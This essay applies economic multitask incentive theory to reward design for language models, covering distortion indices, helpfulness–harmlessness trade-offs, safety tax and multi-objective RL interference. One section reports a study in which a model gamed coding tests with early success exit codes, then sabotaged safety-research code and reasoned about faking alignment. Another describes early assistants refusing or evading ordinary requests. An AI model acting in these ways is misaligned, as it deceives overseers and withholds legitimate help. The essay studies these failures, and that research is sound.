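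In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task by rewarding it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or by weakening the reward for the task that competes with it. If the reward rate for the measured task equals that task's full value, the worker is already doing about the right amount of it, so a small first cut in the rate does little harm, while the neglected task gets more effort.

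Holmström applies similar reasoning to workers who can raise the measure without doing anything useful. Suppose the measure is $e_1+e_2$, the employer values only $e_1$, and each activity costs the worker half its square. At a pay rate of $\alpha$, the worker supplies $\alpha$ of each. The value minus the total cost is then $\alpha-\alpha^2$, which is highest at a rate of one half and falls to zero at a rate of 1. At that rate, the cost of the useless activity cancels the net gain from the useful one.

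He gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test after the introduction of test-based incentives. These cases show that people game measures under strong incentives, but not how often they do so, because scandals are the cases that become known.

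More systematic evidence comes from a study of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, which Holmström also discusses. Firms tended to use their own sales employees, on fixed wages, where individual performance was hard to evaluate, and relied more on independent agents, paid on commission, elsewhere. This fits the theory, although firms may also differ in other ways that affect how they organise sales.

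### Paying for success on both tasks

Weak incentives also reduce the worker's effort on the measured task. An employer who can measure success on both tasks has another option. In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) study an agent for whom the activities are substitutes, so he would rather specialise, and a principal for whom they are complements, so she wants success on both. They find that the best pay scheme must make the agent see the activities as complements, by reserving large rewards for success on several dimensions at once.

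Suppose a worker who specialises succeeds at one task with probability 0.9 and at the other with probability 0.1, while a worker who divides the time equally well between them succeeds at each with probability 0.45. If the employer pays 1 for each success, the worker earns 1.0 on average by specialising and 0.9 by dividing the time. If the employer instead pays 5 for succeeding at both and nothing otherwise, and the outcomes are independent, the worker earns 0.45 on average by specialising and 1.01 by dividing the time. The worker's abilities are the same under both schemes, but the second makes success at one task worth more when the worker also succeeds at the other.

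Holmström and Milgrom's linear scheme cannot do this, because it adds a separate payment for each measure. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to add a model's scores together or to reward it only for doing well on all of them. But MacDonald and Marx's scheme would not help the school in the teacher example, because the school has no measure of higher-order thinking. Nor would it help developers who care about a quality that no grader scores.

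### From workers to AI systems

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the same problem arises in designing rewards for AI. Workers have aims of their own, whereas developers choose the reward that an AI system optimises, but developers and the system still come into conflict whenever that reward differs from what people want. Developers of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for making room for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that cooperative driving may require a weaker reward for arriving quickly, and that developers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

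Because a language model has no income and no dislike of risk, the term $r\sigma^2$ in the economic model has no direct counterpart. The effect of one task on the other still matters, and it was enough to halve the best rate for the teacher even with a noiseless test.

Weakening a model's reward is also more complicated than weakening a worker's. In GRPO, halving a single reward changes nothing, because the differences from the group's mean and the standard deviation both halve, so the advantages stay the same. To weaken an incentive, developers have to lower one reward relative to the others, strengthen the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, or stop training earlier. The drift penalty is the closest thing in training to the teacher's private cost, and the reference policy corresponds to the teaching the teacher would do without a bonus.

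### Attributes left out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which people value, and give the system a reward that depends on only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up part of a limited supply of resources. Their Theorem 1 states that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

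Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only the first two.

Suppose the recommender starts at $(1,1,7,7)$, where the true value is 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the system raises revenue and engagement, it may pass through $(5,5,5,5)$, which is worth 20, the highest possible value. But the reward keeps rising until the system reaches about $(7.1,7.1,0,0)$, which is worth only 14.1. Designers who checked early would have seen a clear improvement.

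Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the missing attributes to their minimum is not always bad for people. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. A big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

One remedy is for the system to hold constant every attribute missing from the reward. Any gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a true gain, but this is difficult when nobody has listed those attributes. Another is for people to keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

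### The distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to language models more directly. In their model, the system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The designers give quality $i$ a true weight $w_i$. The reward gives it a weight $r_i$ if a grader covers it and no weight otherwise. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to aims that it has already internalised. The distortion index is the weight that actually guides the system, divided by the true weight:

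$$D_i=\begin{cases}\lambda\,\dfrac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-\lambda)&\text{if a grader covers quality } i,\\[2mm]1-\lambda&\text{if no grader covers it.}\end{cases}$$

Their Proposition 1 is that the system puts too little effort into the qualities that no grader covers. The proof relies on these qualities having the lowest index. Suppose the system gave one of them at least as much effort as the designers would. At the best allocation for any set of weights, another unit of effort is equally valuable on every quality, so the system would have to give the qualities with a higher index more effort than the designers would. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

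To see how the index works, suppose a model's answers have three qualities with equal true weights, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the total effort budget is 3, and $\lambda=0.5$. The designers would want the model to put one unit of effort into each quality. But their reward overweights brevity and ignores clarity.

| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | Distortion index | Best effort | Chosen effort |
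|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Brevity | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Clarity | 1 | none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |

Clarity loses the most effort, as Proposition 1 implies. Correctness also loses effort, even though its index is above 1, because the much stronger reward for brevity draws effort away from it. A covered quality gets too much effort only when its index exceeds a threshold that depends on all the weights. The threshold is about 1.35 in this example, so Wang and Huang are wrong to state that any index above 1 is enough. Their claim that qualities with a higher index receive more effort holds only when the true weights are equal.

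The index is appealing partly because developers could estimate it before releasing a model. They could measure how strongly a reward model responds to each quality and ask experts how much each quality should count. They would also need $\lambda$, which Wang and Huang propose to estimate by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

The title of their paper is stronger than the proof supports. Proposition 1 shows only that the system falls short of the best possible allocation, whereas reward hacking requires the true objective to get worse. In the example, the true value is 2.67 out of a possible 3, which could still be a large improvement on the model before training.

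### Better graders and better internalised aims

Wang and Huang also claim that wider evaluation and better internalised aims are complements, so that developers should work on them together. They support this with an intuitive argument and do not prove it. If $L$ is the loss from distortion and $\kappa$ is the share of qualities that no grader covers, their claim is

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\kappa\,\partial\lambda}>0.$$

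By the usual definition, this inequality makes the two improvements substitutes. Covering more qualities reduces the loss by less when $\lambda$ is low, which is when the system has internalised the designers' aims. That is plausible, since a system that fully shares those aims would not need grading. In their intuitive argument, they write that internalised aims matter most when evaluation is poor, which describes substitutes, but also that evaluation matters most when aims are well internalised, which describes complements instead.

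A calculation supports the first half. It assumes the same square-root returns, equal true weights and correct reward weights on the covered qualities. When $\lambda=0.5$, reducing the uncovered share from a half to a quarter cuts the loss from 5.1% to 2.9% of the best possible value. When $\lambda=0.25$, it cuts the loss only from 1.0% to 0.7%. Other assumptions might give a different result, so the general claim needs a proof.

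In the same calculation, if no grader covers anything, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the system divides its effort perfectly, like the contractor who works best without a bonus. With $\lambda=0.5$, covering the first third of the qualities raises the loss from zero to 5.7%, and the loss falls only with coverage beyond that. This undermines Wang and Huang's argument that distortion must grow as models gain tools. They reason that each pair of tools can introduce a new quality to check, so graders will cover a shrinking share of the total, but in this example a smaller share does not always mean a larger loss.

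The economic model holds a system's abilities and total effort fixed, so it leaves out a main purpose of training, which is to make the system better at its tasks. Few developers would conclude from the model that they should stop rewarding AI systems.

### What effort means for a language model

A gradient update changes a network's parameters in a direction that raises the reward, rather than dividing a stock of effort among tasks. To first order, a small step that raises one score also raises another if their gradients point in broadly the same direction, and lowers it if they point in opposite directions. Early in training, a model may be able to improve at every task at once.

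Wang and Huang reply that the system need not literally divide its effort, as long as it behaves as if it did. They suggest testing this with a method from consumer economics that checks whether choices under different budgets and prices are consistent with maximising some fixed objective. They leave testing their predictions by experiment to future work, so their model is still a hypothesis about how language models behave.

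The drift penalty allows a more exact account of what plays the part of effort. Suppose training finds the policy that maximises the average of one quality $q_1$, times a rate, minus the divergence from the reference policy. Raising the rate slightly then increases the average of $q_1$ and may also change an unrewarded quality $q_2$. For each unit gained on $q_1$, the change in $q_2$ is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q_1,q_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(q_1)},$$

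with the covariance and variance taken over the model's responses to a prompt. This ratio corresponds to $-C_{12}/C_{22}$ in the teacher formula, if the cost $C$ is the smallest divergence at which a policy can reach given averages of the two qualities.

For example, if answers that score one point higher on brevity tend to score 0.4 points lower on detail, a small push towards brevity lowers the detail score by 0.4 points for each point of brevity gained. This ratio holds only for small changes from the current policy and can change as training proceeds. Actual training only approximates this ideal policy, and some developers use little or no drift penalty.

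### Does a fixed budget assume the answer?

Holmström and Milgrom let $C_{12}$ be positive or negative, so they can describe either substitutes or complements. A fixed budget removes that choice, because once it is used up, more effort on one quality means less on another. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) notes that in models of working time, a time limit acts as if the tasks were substitutes and can lead workers to specialise even when there is no incentive problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource limit and Wang and Huang's budget both build in such a trade-off. Their theorems show what follows from scarcity but are not evidence that the qualities of a language model's answers compete.

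A model's resources are sometimes scarce. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan treat a model's budget as the amount of computation it may use when answering. If an answer about medication has to fit in 100 words, a longer warning leaves less room for the explanation. But a limit forces a trade-off only when the model reaches it. In the remainder problem, the brevity reward allowed almost 200 tokens, and the model trained on both rewards gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens. It had room for at least part of a derivation, so a shortage of tokens can't explain the wrong answer.

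Wang and Huang concede that their result is weaker when qualities are correlated. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, a reward for accuracy also improves coherence. They maintain that some neglect remains unless the overlap is perfect, but they do not calculate how much.

The shortfall in an unrewarded quality can be very small if it shares effort with a rewarded one. Suppose two qualities have equal true weights, square-root returns and $\lambda=0.5$, and the designers reward only the first, with the correct weight. The second ends up 37% below the level they would choose if the qualities depend on separate kinds of effort. The shortfall is 7% if half of the second quality comes from the same effort as the first, and about 0.1% if nine tenths does. It stays this small only while the model keeps earning the reward through the shared effort. If the model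 learns to raise its accuracy score by memorising answers, coherence no longer benefits.

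## Whether helpfulness, harmlessness and task success help or hinder one another

Economic theory does not settle whether the qualities of a language model's answers are complements or substitutes in production, so researchers have to measure it. The results depend on the pair of qualities, the model and the training data.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, provides an early measurement. People chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Preference models trained on these choices supplied the reward for training an assistant.

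Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to almost any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness could still improve. A model can score well on harmlessness just by recognising harmful requests and declining them, which is much easier than learning to be helpful. The data added to the problem because people marked the more harmful response, so the model never learned how to reply excellently to a harmful request, for instance by explaining the danger and trying to change the user's mind.

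Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem of evasive answers. People judged the later assistants, trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, to be very helpful and much less harmful than assistants trained for helpfulness alone, so making an assistant harmless did not require making it evasive.

Bai and colleagues also measured the tension in the preference models. They trained each model on 42,000 comparisons, in mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less sensitive to the balance. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. However, a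 good preference model does not guarantee that an assistant trained with it will learn to make the same distinction.

More recent work measures needless refusals directly, using harmless requests that sound dangerous. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trained two models together, one to answer users and the other to suggest improvements when an answer was unsafe or too cautious. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised harmful requests. Needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse. The experiment shows that a system can become safer and refuse less at the same time, but not that one model could do as well alone, because the second model also helps when users ask questions. Safe-completion training and Safe RLHF pursue both improvements by changing the reward.

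### What safety training costs in task success

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by safety training an alignment tax or safety tax. In the 2022 experiments, small models did worse on standard language tests after training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same as before when it did. The large models also improved at programming, although their feedback contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues caution that size may not fully explain the difference, because the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so may have suited large models better.

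Safety training can reduce task performance much more in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, to imitate 1,000 examples of safe answers to harmful questions. They did this with two datasets. SafeChain's examples reason at length before refusing. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-line thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

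| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more accurate and more harmful, and safety training reversed both changes. Safety training with DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training.

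Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but their results on two other models suggest that the training data also matters. After training on SafeChain, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point on the science test, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, yet its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so its loss reflects damage from training rather than a trade-off with safety. A DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain, and the researchers suspect that examples do less damage when they resemble a model's own writing.

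Alternatively, DirectRefusal may teach a model to stop thinking after one line, whatever the question. A study cited in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) complicates this explanation, because shorter reasoning in its safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. The paper also cites a method that protects reasoning during safety training by freezing the parameters that reasoning depends on most.

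The measure of harm is debatable too. One of the questions in *Safety Tax* is what "the f word" is in Spanish. The moderation model labels an answer offensive and a refusal harmless, but someone learning Spanish might well find the refusal needless. Some of the measured gain in safety may therefore be a loss of helpfulness.

Huang and colleagues used only imitation, and they warn that reinforcement learning may give different results. Papers also define the tax differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that safety training inevitably makes, which assumes an answer to whether safety training must sacrifice anything. It adds that the known remedies reduce the tax but leave a little of it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, if there is one, which allows for safety training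 that causes no drop.

### When a model games its task score

Training for task success can also reduce harmlessness, particularly when the model learns to cheat. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end a test program early with an exit code that signals success.

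When the model learned to cheat on programming tests, its behaviour also got worse on unrelated measures. When asked to help with a codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It reasoned about faking good behaviour in half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

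The task score and harmlessness moved in opposite directions here because the model gamed the tasks, not because it became better at programming. In one variant, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The harm therefore depended partly on how the model learned to interpret cheating. A developer who looked only at the task reward would have seen little difference between the two versions. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks, so the study shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

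### When one reward falls as others rise

These studies all changed one aim and measured the effect on another. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) instead trained on several rewards at once and checked whether each improved. Most of their experiments use mathematics problems and three pass-or-fail rewards. The accuracy reward checks the final answer. The clarity reward requires a marked final answer and visible steps, though words like "first" and "then" can be enough to count as steps. The conciseness reward requires a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

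They compared ten methods, nine from earlier work and one of their own. These included equal weights, weights that change during training, and methods that combine the gradients of the separate rewards. They call it interference when an objective falls from its peak by more than both the noise and 15% of its range, while another objective improves after that peak.

Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the instruction-tuned one, all ten methods caused interference, although one barely met the definition. Under the other nine, accuracy started at 0.48, peaked at 0.53–0.58 and ended at 0.38–0.46. On the third model, the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only equal weighting caused interference.

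Reinforcement learning is often unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained the base Qwen2.5 model on each reward alone.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.89 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.13 | 0.95 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.36 | 0.99 | 113 |

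Training on accuracy alone also made the model much clearer and roughly halved the length of its responses, so up to a point the accuracy reward helped with all three objectives. Training on clarity alone raised accuracy to about 0.48 at first, but accuracy later fell to 0.13. With all three rewards, accuracy dropped 0.14 from its peak, compared with 0.06 when accuracy was the only reward, so most of the decline came from combining the rewards.

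### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain such declines with a law about a single, small training step. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to a prompt, and let $s(y)$ be that response's combined score. An idealised step chooses the new policy $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[s]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The second term works like the drift penalty, but it measures the distance from the current policy instead of the reference policy. The solution multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the score:

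$$p^+(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1+\eta s$, and $Z$ is close to $1+\eta\bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. This gives

$$p^+(y)\approx p(y)\,\bigl[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\bigr],$$

so a response becomes more likely if it scores above average. To find the effect on one objective, multiply both sides by its reward $r_m(y)$ and add over all responses:

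$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m]-\mathbb{E}_p[r_m]\approx\eta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_p[r_m s]-\mathbb{E}_p[r_m]\,\bar s\bigr)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s).$$

An objective improves if responses that do well on it also tend to get high combined scores, and declines if they tend to get low ones. Conflict with one other reward is not enough to make it decline. If the combined score is a plain sum, the covariance is

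$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\ne m}\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

The first term is never negative. An objective declines only when its negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh its own variance.

Suppose a model can give four responses to a mathematics problem, and the total reward for each is the sum of the three rewards. The last column shows each response's probability after one step with $\eta=0.1$.

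| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Sum | Probability | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, long, no clear steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.474 |
| B: wrong, short, clear steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.320 |
| C: wrong, long, clear steps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.194 |
| D: correct, short, clear steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

The average sum is 1.32. Accuracy averages 0.5, and its product with the sum averages $0.49\times1+0.01\times3=0.52$. The covariance is $0.52-0.5\times1.32=-0.14$, so the step lowers average accuracy by about 0.014, to 0.486. Clarity rises by 0.016 and conciseness by 0.022. Accuracy falls because nearly all the correct responses are type A, which scores below average, even though the best response, D, is also correct.

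### What the law misses

The derivation assumes that training adjusts the probabilities for each prompt separately. In practice, all prompts share parameters and the algorithm uses only a few sampled responses. Lu and Jiang tested how well the covariance predicts actual declines. On an instruction-following test, a reward they call helpfulness had negative covariance on 42% of prompts, far more than the other rewards, and ended 0.04 below its starting value. The predictions were less accurate on other tasks. The table covers runs with equal weights.

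| Objective | Prompts with negative covariance | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on school mathematics | 0% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 0% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Coverage of the reference summary | 2% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness on safety questions | 29% | 0.39 | 0.72 |

The covariance did not indicate a problem in programming or summarization, even though programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens and summaries from 44 to about 4. It wrongly indicated a problem for helpfulness on safety questions, where the average covariance was slightly negative but helpfulness improved. This last result is weak evidence about real helpfulness or harmlessness, because the helpfulness reward only counts words, up to a limit, and the harmlessness grader detects toxic language rather than dangerous advice.

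The programming task could not have produced the warning. It has two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards, one for passing the tests and one for conciseness. A program that passes its tests therefore has a total score at least as high as any program that fails them, so the covariance between the test reward and the total score can't be negative. The same is true of the two rewards in the remainder problem.

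Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the law covering only a single step. But many small gains would still add up to a gain, so the losses must come from something the derivation leaves out. The hardest prompts are one plausible source. If every sampled program fails its tests, conciseness is the only reward that distinguishes them, and training makes the model briefer. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, it may then write shorter programs for problems it used to solve.

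### A real limit or interference during learning

When one objective falls as another rises, the model may have reached a real limit, where no policy available to it does well on both. Or such a policy may exist but training moves the model away from it, which is interference during learning. Lu and Jiang's definition includes both cases because it counts any sufficiently large decline.

A single training step isn't enough to tell them apart. If we remove response D from the example and give its 1% to response A, no response is both correct and clear, but a step with $\eta=0.1$ still lowers accuracy by 0.015, almost the same as before. The difference appears only if the idealised training continues. Accuracy then falls towards zero without D, as response B takes over, whereas with D it falls to about 0.30 and then climbs towards 1, because D has the highest score. Real training may never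 reach this recovery, because a group of eight samples from the initial model would include D only about 8% of the time.

The most direct evidence of interference is a policy that does better across the rewards. Developers can look for one by changing the weights, the order of training or the data, or by sampling many responses and checking whether any earn every reward. Finding such a policy rules out a real limit, but a failed search is weaker evidence that a limit exists, since further training might still produce a better policy.

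Two rewards in the instruction-following experiment were compatible, although they appear to conflict. One favoured responses of up to 150 words, and the other favoured responses shorter than the running average. With equal weights, the model scored 0.72 on the first and 0.90 on the second. With more weight on the first, it scored 0.99 and 0.96, but its score for following instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.61. None of the methods beat equal weights on all three scores.

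The three scores add up to 2.56 in the run with unequal weights and 2.31 in the run with equal weights. The equal-weight run was trained to maximise this sum, so its training had not found the best policy available. The conciseness threshold depends on each run's own responses, but without that score the unequal-weight run still has the higher total, 1.61 against 1.41.

The mathematics experiment gives the opposite result. The three rewards summed to 2.32 after training on all of them, and to 2.03 after training on accuracy alone. The combined run lost accuracy but gained more on clarity and conciseness, so the loss is at least partly a trade that the reward rule encouraged. Lu and Jiang's method raises the weight of an objective whose covariance is low, and in one setting it eventually gave accuracy 74% of the weight. Accuracy ended at 0.44 instead of 0.36, but the average response grew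 from 116 to 189 tokens. This looks like a trade-off between accuracy and length, although a policy that was both brief and more accurate may have been possible.

Across three models, the gradients of the different rewards mostly pointed in weakly similar or unrelated directions and rarely opposed each other. This suggests that the rewards do not conflict strongly near the current policy, but it is little evidence about policies far from it.

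### The same rewards on different models

Accuracy also fell on several larger models, from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral 8B, while responses shrank to about 100 tokens. On Qwen3-8B, however, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 as responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. The three rewards can therefore improve together, at least on Qwen3-8B, but the other models may lack the ability to solve the problems briefly.

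The four-response example suggests that models differ partly because they start with different response probabilities. If the responses and rewards stay the same but the model starts with a 10% chance of giving response D and a 40% chance of giving response A, idealised training lowers accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.49 before raising it towards 1.

Lu and Jiang offer a more general version of this explanation. Let $V$ be the average combined score and $V^*$ its best possible value. They prove that under certain conditions

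$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2\ \ge\ \mu\,(V^*-V).$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient can vanish only when the score is at its maximum, so training does not stall at a poor policy. The constant $\mu$ is larger when the model already gives the best response with high probability, and it depends on how changes to the parameters affect the model's outputs. If $\mu$ is close to zero or negative, training may settle on responses that satisfy only the easy rewards.

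Calculating $\mu$ for real language models would take too much computation, and a training method loosely based on the theory did not bring the hoped-for gains. The theory is therefore an untested explanation of the differences between models. Even a large $\mu$ would ensure only that the combined score rises, which can happen while the score on one objective falls.

Size does not explain the differences either. Bai and colleagues found that safety training hurt larger models less, but in the mathematics experiments Qwen3-1.7B avoided interference under nine of ten methods, while several models at least four times its size lost accuracy. A model that does well with one set of rewards can also do badly with another. The model whose answers became shorter but less often correct in the remainder problem was also a Qwen3-1.7B.

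## Adding the scores: how a weighted sum sets the rate of exchange

When developers add scores with fixed weights, a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another at a constant rate, however bad the answer already is. Some balanced policies can't be reached this way with any choice of weights. The rate that training actually applies can also be very different from the one the developers wrote down.

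### Balanced policies that no weights select

Suppose a model could learn any of three policies. One averages 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, another averages the reverse, and a balanced one averages 0.45 on both. With a weight of $w$ on correctness and $1-w$ on brevity, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the first two policies always has the highest total. If the balanced policy averaged 0.55 on both, it would have the highest total only when $w$ was between 0.45 and 0.55.

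On a chart with one score on each axis, all pairs of scores with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and changing the weights tilts the line. Maximising the sum moves the line outwards to the last available policy it can touch. Maximising the sum therefore misses any policy that lies in a dent in the frontier, which is the set of policies that no other policy beats on both scores. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a reason to change the weights during training.

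The dent matters less if the designers care only about averages. A model that follows each extreme policy half the time averages 0.5 on both scores, which is higher than 0.45. Each of its answers is still lopsided, though, like those of the research assistant described earlier.

### Written weights and effective weights

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward can influence training only if it differs among them. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, show how this alters the weights. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of signal $k$ within the group, and let $z_k$ be the number of standard deviations by which a response exceeds the mean. Then

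$$\sum_k w_k r_k=\sum_k w_k\mu_k+\sum_k (w_k\sigma_k)\,z_k.$$

The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. In the second term, the effective weight on signal $k$ is $w_k\sigma_k$.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result for the correlation between a signal and the advantage. In a very large group with uncorrelated signals, this correlation equals the signal's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Suppose two signals have equal weights, vary independently, and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. The total has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the correlations are 0.24 and 0.97, and the second signal has four times as much influence on the advantage as the first.

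Pass-or-fail rewards can easily differ this much. If a share $p$ of responses passes, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When 1% of responses are correct and 20% are brief, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4, so the correctness reward has less influence. The gap is wider in raw points because, by Lu and Jiang's covariance law, a small step raises the two pass rates in proportion to their variances, which are 0.01 and 0.16. If training later makes 99% of responses brief, the standard deviation of the brevity reward falls to 0.1, which changes the effective weights even though the written weights stay the same.

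*Two is better than one* (2026) tested the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two signals, one of which measured the model's certainty in its own answers. When the researchers added the signals at their original scales, accuracy peaked early and then drifted down. When they standardised each signal first, accuracy stayed at its peak of 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

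### Signals that overlap

If developers add the same signal twice, it counts double. Partial overlap has a smaller effect of the same kind. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, calculate it for signals that each have a standard deviation of 1. If $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between signals $j$ and $k$, the covariance of signal $k$ with the total is

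$$w_k+\sum_{j\ne k}w_j\rho_{jk}.$$

Suppose three signals each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. Their covariances with the total are 1.9, 1.9 and 1, so the first two each have nearly twice the influence of the third.

Olaleye and colleagues measured the overlap between rewards while training a model to call software functions. They set every secondary reward to zero whenever the accuracy reward was zero, so the rewards tended to rise and fall together. The covariances between rewards would have made up 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

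This is not always a mistake. Designers may want to reward both accuracy and good formatting, even if the two often go together. But if two graders measure the same quality, the designers have rewarded it twice.

### What standardising the total loses

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out a further problem, which occurs even when the signals have equal scales. Suppose a model gives two responses to a prompt, and two graders pass or fail each response. If the first response fails both graders and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both instead, the totals are 0 and 2. The standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues calculate by dividing by $n-1$, is 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Dividing each total's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of ±0.71 in both cases, so the model gets no stronger push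 towards a response that passes both graders than towards one that passes only one.

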